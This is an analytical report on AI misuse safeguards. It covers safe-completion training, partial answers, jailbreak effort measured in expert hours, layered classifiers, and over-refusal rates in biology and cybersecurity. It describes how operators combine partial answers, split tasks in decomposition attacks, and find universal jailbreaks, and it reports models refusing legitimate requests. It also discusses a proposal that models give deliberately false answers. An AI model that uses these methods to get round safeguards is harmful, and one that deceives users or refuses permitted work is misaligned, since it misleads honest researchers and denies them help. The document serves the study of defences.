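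OpenAI's rules on crime used to depend on what the user seemed to be asking for, but now depend on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Someone who asks how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods, but not instructions. Stated intent still matters, but it can only make the model more restrictive. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others.

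The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a partial answer, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safer. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one grader scores each answer's safety, s, from 0 for a serious violation of the rules to 1 for none. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can count as helpful because it does what the user asked or because it offers a good alternative. The reward is

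r = h × s

The scores below are invented, for a request that could be either innocent or harmful.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with a few details missing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General explanation without the details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because the formula multiplies the two scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation. A flat refusal also gets a low reward when the model could have said something useful. But the method depends on an accurate safety grader. If the grader scored the second answer 0.7 for safety instead of 0.5, the answer's reward would be 0.63, and training would push the model towards revealing too much.

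### Milder failures

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with AI models grading the responses. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5 responded safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training, so the smaller models provide better evidence about the method. In that comparison, safe completion improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on innocent and malicious ones, with a small decline on malicious requests about illegal acts.

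The safe responses also became more helpful. In the matched pair, their helpfulness on malicious requests rose by over one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

The most relevant result for misuse is that GPT-5's unsafe answers were less severe than o3's. Among the unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the matched pair, safe completion was about as safe as refusal training on these prompts and roughly half a point more helpful. Human reviewers also judged responses to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's rules. In the matched pair, they rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe with safe completion than with refusal training. They rated half as many as clearly unsafe for GPT-5 as for o3.

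OpenAI has kept the approach. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2's safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure of responses to difficult prompts, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on safe completions for GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October. The reward formula may have changed since 2025. The safe completion rate counts any response that breaks no rule, including a flat refusal, so it doesn't show how often these models give partial answers.

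Outright refusals still matter for some requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model, with its separate biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

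### Can an operator collect the pieces?

The case for partial answers is that they limit what an operator gains from any one reply, but an operator can ask again and put the replies together.

Suppose one model mistakenly answers a request in full 10% of the time and refuses otherwise. Another model always answers but gives at most 30% of the detail in each reply. If the tries are independent, the usual retry formula gives the first column of results.

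| Tries | Refuse-or-comply: chance of a full answer | Partial, same details each time: share revealed | Partial, random details each time: average share revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 30% | 83% |
| 20 | 88% | 30% | 99.9% |

On a single try, the refuse-or-comply model reveals 10% of the detail on average, while the partial-answer model reveals 30%. Over 20 tries, the refuse-or-comply model does much worse, as long as the partial-answer model always withholds the same details. If each partial answer reveals a different random part, partial answers do worse than refusals at every point in the table.

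Real models probably fall somewhere in between. A model might reveal different parts of the same 60% of the detail each time and never give the other 40%. An operator who kept asking would then collect nearly all of the 60% but nothing beyond it. How much protection this gives depends on what is in the missing 40%. If it includes a step that the operator can't work out or look up, the project may fail. But an expert might need only what the model reveals.

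A person can get around a limit on the detail in each reply by combining several replies, but a rule against a kind of content, such as exact quantities, can hold across all of them. OpenAI's rules restrict particular kinds of help, including step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting, which should make what is withheld more consistent. But the graders that set the reward are given only the prompt and the final response, so they don't lower the reward when an answer supplies the piece that was missing from an answer in another conversation.

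The published tests don't settle whether several partial answers together reveal more than any one of them does. Yuan and colleagues could have tested this by grading their four answers to each prompt together, but they graded each one separately. The GPT-6 Astra card describes a stricter test, in which attackers adapt over several turns and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of n attempts. This accounts for retrying, but the card doesn't describe anyone combining the harmless answers.

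Evidence from decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into separate questions, supports the objection. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's combined answers were about as useful for harm as other models', despite its partial refusals. This shows that partial answers do little against a well-planned split. But each question covered a different piece of the task, so the tests don't show whether repeating one question would reveal more each time.

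A company could make partial answers harder to collect by considering a user's history. OpenAI says that a system called "safety context" combines warning signs from different conversations, and that Astra can withhold more from users OpenAI has flagged as high risk. An operator who switches accounts would avoid much of this. Partial answers may also make operators harder to flag. Someone who gets 50 outlines may look like a curious student and stand out less than someone who gets 50 refusals, unless the company also records what the model withheld.

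### Checking what an answer leaves out

A partial answer protects people only if it leaves out the dangerous part. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, a July study of biology assistants, Mahato (2026) tried to check whether answers did so when they passed through filters that a business might add to another company's model. Each filter could allow an answer, add a warning, remove part of the answer or refuse.

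Mahato tested three filters on each of two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To pass, a combination of filter and model had to intervene more often on risky requests than on harmless ones about the same topic, and rarely intervene on ordinary biology questions. Two of the six combinations passed, both with Claude.

The provider's own refusals blocked all 47 risky requests and 21 of the 47 matching harmless ones before either filter ran, a difference of 55.3 percentage points. One filter left this difference unchanged, and the other reduced it to 51.1 points by blocking two more harmless requests. No risky request reached either filter, so this test can't show that the filters were useless. It does show that a business could easily credit its own filter with blocking requests the provider had already refused.

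Both combinations then failed a test on 104 new pairs because each blocked at least 30% of harmless requests, above the 20% limit. One filter did catch three risky requests that the provider had let through, without blocking any additional harmless ones.

Counting interventions doesn't show what is left in an answer, so Mahato also tested whether AI models could check the text. Mahato asked models from three families to score answers with known changes, such as added or deleted operational details. The scores moved in the right direction for only 36% to 59% of the changes, below the required 90%. No model qualified as a checker, so Mahato does not claim that the filters removed dangerous content.

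Better checkers seem possible, since accuracy improved when Mahato asked about one criterion at a time and used ranked categories instead of a continuous score. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about safe completion, which also relies on AI graders to judge how much an answer reveals. OpenAI's graders may be more reliable than the ones Mahato tested, because they apply detailed rules and OpenAI's human reviewers broadly agreed with the graders.

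### Answers meant to mislead

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the on-screen trial with biology novices, propose going further and giving convincing but wrong answers. They argue that a refusal is easy to recognise and leads a determined person to look elsewhere, while a misleading answer makes the person more confident and wastes their time. They say they observed that refusals were often less effective than misleading answers, but they report no experiment comparing the two.

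The reasoning is plausible for novices who collect many answers. In the earlier example, only 2% of the model's responses are correct, but refusals are easy to discard, so a novice who picks at random from the rest is right 25% of the time. If the model replaced every refusal with a convincing falsehood, a random pick would be right only 2% of the time, and asking again wouldn't help.

False answers would offer much less protection against someone who can test them or compare several chatbots, since correct answers should agree more often than invented ones. Researchers could compare false answers with refusals directly by giving volunteers harmless tasks, with one group receiving refusals and the other false answers, and measuring how long each group took and how many people succeeded.

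The greater problem is that a model that can't reliably recognise an operator would also give false answers to honest researchers, doctors and security staff. A researcher who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a false answer may ruin an experiment or injure someone. Once people learned that a company deliberately gave false answers, they would have reason to doubt every answer on a sensitive subject. A false answer would be easier to defend if the company were certain that an account belonged to an operator, but then it could ban the account instead.

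Even an ordinary partial answer can mislead if it hides that something is missing. In their 480-person study, Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a vague or incomplete response that appears cooperative and never says it is withholding anything. The finding that such answers cut negative reactions by more than half doesn't directly apply to GPT-5, because in OpenAI's published example GPT-5 says openly that it can't give the detailed instructions, then offers general guidance. People might like this less than an answer that hides the omission, but they would know to look for the rest.

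The study is also limited because its US participants acted out assigned motives and judged single, prepared responses. Someone with a real deadline might be much less pleased with a vague answer. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely gave partial answers by default, and that reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal. OpenAI's formula is one way to correct that.

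### What refusals cost honest users

Refusals of legitimate requests can be very common. Mahato found that the provider refused 33.1% of legitimate biology questions sent to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none sent to Gemini 3.5 or o4-mini. A business that builds on either Claude model can't reduce those rates with its own filter, because the provider refuses before that filter applies. The questions came from a public collection designed to detect over-refusal, so the rates for everyday biology questions are probably lower. People had not yet finished cross-checking the collection's labels.

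A model that refuses fewer safe questions can also end up answering more dangerous ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model correctly answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Mahato's because SecureBio used different questions.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* covered 2,390 computer security requests from students in a defence competition. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate varied widely by task. They refused 43.8% of requests about *hardening*, which means making a system more difficult to attack, 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, and none of the requests about reading activity logs.

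Wording had a large effect. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the statements of authorisation from those requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some distrust of such statements is reasonable, because operators make them too, but it means that honest defenders get less help when they explain their situation.

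The models in the study date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different. It is also unclear whether the 12.2% includes generic answers without usable detail. The paper counts such answers as refusals, but Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the same figure as outright refusals only.

Partial answers reduce the harm from over-refusal most for the people who need the least help. A student who wants to understand how an attack works loses little when a model omits the details, but a professional often needs them. A generic reply may help a defender in the middle of an attack no more than a refusal would.

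OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they can also hinder honest users. It therefore lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This limits an operator to what the weaker model can do, but it also limits a defender with a difficult problem.

### Judging the help instead of the person

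Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose ignoring what people say about their intentions. They gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions. All three refused one and complied with the other. Their framework instead rates the technical content of a request on five properties:

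| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying |
| Offensive risk | How much harm that attack could do |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would supply |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest people make such requests |

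For example, a model that checks a program for common flaws contributes little to an attack. It contributes much more if it also writes code that exploits the flaws, and nearly everything if it then finds targets and runs the code against them.

A company can turn the ratings into its own rules. The strictest example from Linder and colleagues allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Such a rule would block many useful requests, but a looser one could weigh all five properties. Under either rule, defenders would no longer lose help by saying they were authorised, and operators would gain nothing by falsely claiming authorisation.

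The framework is not yet ready for practical use. Experts assigned the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed, and the rating for how often honest people make a request is especially subjective. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that rating each request separately misses attacks split into harmless-looking parts, a weakness that safe completion shares.

As extensions, they suggest partial answers for borderline requests and fuller access for people whose identity the company has verified. OpenAI already uses the second for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on controlling who can use it. This spares approved researchers both refusals and vague answers, but an operator who gains approval or takes over an approved account would get the same full answers.

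## Layered safeguards and the hours they cost experts

A company can combine refusals, partial answers and control over who gets access. Leading developers often use several safeguards together, so an operator who gets past the model's training still has to get past a classifier and keep an account open. Each layer can fail, but together they may add a lot of work. The clearest public measurements of that work come from the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts attack companies' systems to test them.

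### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published how long its experts had needed to find a universal jailbreak for several systems:

| What the experts attacked | Expert time |
|---|---|
| A leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A leading system released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, requests outside biology | 10 minutes |
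| The same model, biological misuse | 5 hours |
| A recent model from a less protected developer, biological misuse | 30 minutes |
| An open-weight model | 20 minutes |

The institute's claim that effort rose about 40-fold comes from the first two rows. An expert could break the earlier system by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, while the later system required a new and more complex attack. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well, getting the models to comply with 98% and 89% of harmful requests.

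The institute doesn't name the systems or say whether the same company made both. Its figures show that recent models from two developers can differ more than tenfold, so part of the 40-fold increase may reflect a difference between companies rather than six months of progress. It also gives only one time for each system, and the time needed to find something new depends partly on luck, though luck probably doesn't explain most of a gap between minutes and hours.

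Seven hours is also closer to the best case than the typical one. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, because some classifiers cover only that subject and few honest people need the most dangerous answers. Protection can vary within a single category of misuse, and the UK AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. The institute eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

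More capable models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak. The institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that its classifier can't. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

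### What each layer adds

The UK AI Security Institute credits the progress in biology to better safety training, real-time monitoring, and more work to find and fix universal jailbreaks. These safeguards add to an operator's work in different ways.

Its example of better training is OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. If this makes familiar jailbreaks fail, an operator has to search for new ones. The protection is part of the model, so it needs no second system.

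With a classifier in place, the operator must find an input that gets past both the model and the classifier. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose one jailbreak in ten gets past the model and one in ten gets past the classifier. If their mistakes are independent, one in 100 gets past both, but if the same jailbreaks work on both, the rate is one in ten. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared mistakes less likely.

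Bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. They matter because an operator who can copy a published jailbreak hardly has to search for one. Once a company has fixed the known jailbreaks, the operator has to find a new one, and fast patching can force the operator to repeat that search. OpenAI has a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

A failed attempt can lead to penalties against the account. OpenAI can respond to suspicious behaviour by monitoring an account more closely, switching it to a version of the model that refuses more, removing its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or banning it. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can label each request by user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. These penalties are much weaker if OpenAI can't tell that several accounts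 belong to the same person.

Identity checks make it harder to get a replacement account, and they let a company be stricter with everyone it hasn't checked. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks that asked it to prove a software flaw was real by writing code that exploits it. With the ordinary safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of these tasks. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved security workers, it completed 92%. This difference makes a verified account more valuable to steal, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

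### Anthropic's first classifiers

Classifiers have the most detailed published tests of any of these layers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. An AI model wrote harmful and harmless examples based on the list, and the researchers varied them with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They used the results to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The second classifier reassesses the answer after each word or word fragment, so it can stop the answer partway through.

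Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No submitted report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's. When the researchers required full detail and combined each person's results across all their attempts, as an operator would, the best participant had answers to six.

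Sharma and colleagues argue that getting six answers out of ten would still leave most long projects unfinished. If a project needs ten detailed answers and each has a 60% chance of being available, an operator gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. They present this as an illustration, and it assumes every answer is equally hard to get. In the test, only four reports got an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. A real operator could concentrate on the missing answers or look them up elsewhere, and an expert might manage with partial ones. On the other hand, the grading rewarded long answers that happened to mention the right topics, so some of the answers counted as successes were probably not very useful.

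The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, a rate too high for a commercial product. The thousands of hours of testing therefore don't show how a usable version would perform.

The researchers then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It increased refusals of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. However, nobody was paid to spend thousands of hours attacking this version, and people who can adapt their attacks are much harder to stop than a fixed set of attempts.

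Sharma and colleagues also tested the layers separately, by running a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the original system:

| Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

If attempts were independent, an operator would need about seven to get an answer past refusal training alone and 200 to get one past all three layers. The sample is unfavourable to refusal training, which looks nearly useless here, because the participants had already disguised their questions, often so heavily that even a model with no safeguards gave a poor answer. The table doesn't show how many plainly worded requests the training would have stopped.

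### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed weaknesses in this design. The classifier that checked answers couldn't see the questions, so it missed some harmful answers that looked harmless on their own. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

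This worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so the final system adds a first stage that takes almost none. This stage is a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces internally as it writes. The probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines their two scores. A false alarm from the probe leads only to a closer check, so the probe can be very sensitive without causing many refusals.

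The table compares the four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
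| Question and answer judged together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both full classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The red team spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts. It found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover and did not get answers to all eight questions.

Cunningham and colleagues call this the most robust of the four, but one discovery is very little evidence for that. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the earlier design's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty's terms and questions also changed between tests. The saving in computation is much clearer than the gain in security.

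The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but when Cunningham's group tested its own version of the earlier design, it refused only 0.073%. The new rate is one request in 2,000, and some of the refused requests were presumably harmful. The honest people who were refused are probably concentrated in a few fields, since the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the full classifiers did.

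No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that could get the two-stage system to match an unrestricted model on every question. But expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, so a bounty programme that ends without one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Figures for current models

OpenAI has published results for its GPT-6 models, which it released in September 2026. It tested the models without their classifiers, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by other AI models. These are some of the refusal rates:

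| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biological risk | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Severe violence | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI instructed the attacking models to find prompts that worked on earlier GPT models. But Astra can't simply have learned to recognise the attackers' style, since half the prompts came from an attacking model that contributed nothing to its training.

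Luna's results fit the UK institute's finding that robustness depends more on effort than on capability. Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's standard tests of biological capability, yet it refused far more of the jailbreaks. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher refusal scores may come from a tendency to refuse too much, including legitimate requests.

When SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards switched on, it refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%, so an honest biologist asking questions like these would be refused almost five times as often.

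OpenAI says some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. One part of its automated search for them used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies also tested the system, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. These results suggest the product is well defended, but they can't be added to the UK institute's series because OpenAI doesn't report how many hours an expert would need to get past the safeguards.

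### What an expert-hour leaves out

An operator who finds a universal jailbreak can use it for the whole project. In the earlier worked example, a project needs 100 answers and operators persist for 20 working days on average. A single seven-hour delay would stop only about 4% of the people who would otherwise have finished. If the company patched each jailbreak after a day's use and every replacement took another seven hours, the delays would stop about 35%. The protection provided by a given number of expert hours therefore depends heavily on how fast the company patches.

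Only one person has to find a way past the safeguards if others can copy it. The 10-minute figure came from a system with a publicly known weakness, so someone else had already done most of the work. A novice with the same information might have taken only slightly longer than the expert.

The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice without a jailbreak to copy would take far longer than its experts to develop something like the seven-hour attack, though it hasn't measured this. Some novices would never succeed. In the worked example, if novices took ten times as long as the experts, even a one-time delay would stop about 35% of them.

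Expert tests also tend to leave out the risk of losing an account. The institute works with the companies whose systems it attacks, so its experts presumably don't have to start again after a ban. Anthropic's red team made an average of 114 attempts an hour on the final classifier system. At that pace, the 30 hours spent on the one serious jailbreak would have involved about 3,400 attempts. An ordinary customer would probably lose the account long before sending that many suspicious requests. For someone without permission to attack the system, the number of attempts may be a bigger obstacle than the hours.

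In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems with less human effort. Future tests should therefore also report how many requests, accounts and hours of computing an attack uses. A company that counts suspicious requests could still catch an automated attack, even if running it takes a person very little time.

The time it takes to get a model to comply doesn't measure how much harm the safeguards prevent. The institute's success rates of 98% and 89% count answers obtained, and most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed even with models that ran without safety classifiers. Seven hours of protection may be far too little if the answers supply the one step an operator couldn't work out, though ten minutes may be enough if they add little to a web search.

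### What the delay buys

The UK AI Security Institute argues for safeguards because they give defenders time to prepare, known as the "adaptation buffer", but it doesn't claim that they will prevent all misuse. The buffer is temporary because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly. More developers will therefore be able to build one, and some won't protect it well.

Closed models' lead over open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long this period lasts. At the end of 2025, AISI estimated the lead at four to eight months for general ability. In July 2026, it reported that recent open-weight models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could match Astra's hacking skills between January and April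 2027.

A few months can be valuable in cybersecurity because defenders can use the stronger model first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers, who can fix them before an unprotected model finds them. But this depends on defenders having access, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate security work more than the company ultimately wanted. If the safeguards slow defenders as much as attackers, much of the benefit disappears.

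The argument is weaker for biology, because improving disease surveillance or stockpiling protective equipment is likely to take years. A delay of a few months would help mainly by shortening the time society is exposed. It would also protect mostly against people who need easy access, since a skilled group may find a jailbreak on the day a model comes out.

### Moving to a less protected model

An operator who encounters strong safeguards on one model can switch to a less protected one. The UK institute's experts needed 5 hours to jailbreak a well-defended closed model for biological misuse, 30 minutes for another developer's model and 20 minutes for an open-weight one.

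This limits how long one company's safeguards can delay an operator. Suppose an open-weight model could do the same job with three hours of extra work, plus 20 minutes to jailbreak it. Because the operator could switch to that model, the closed model's safeguards would delay the operator by at most 3 hours and 20 minutes, even if beating them took 1,000 hours. Strengthening them would add no delay until the alternatives became worse or better protected.

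Layered safeguards can hinder an operator much more when no other model can do the job. An operator who wants a scam message has many substitutes, but one who wants to find new flaws in a well-protected browser may have very few. The safeguards are therefore most valuable on a new model's newest abilities, and they lose value as competitors catch up. Even when alternatives exist, some operators won't know which one is good enough or won't have the hardware to run it.

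Differences in robustness between companies are easier to fix than the problem of open-weight models. If robustness depends mainly on effort, a developer whose model takes 30 minutes to jailbreak could adopt the defences its rivals already use. Anthropic's final system suggests that the extra computation is no longer much of a reason to go without them. If its earlier design added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, as in the 2025 study, the new one would add less than 1%.

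Developers of open-weight models have to build in any lasting protection before release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it and has nothing to refuse. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training might restore what the developers had left out. To restore it, an operator would need suitable data and the skill to retrain a model, which is much more than they would need to remove a refusal.
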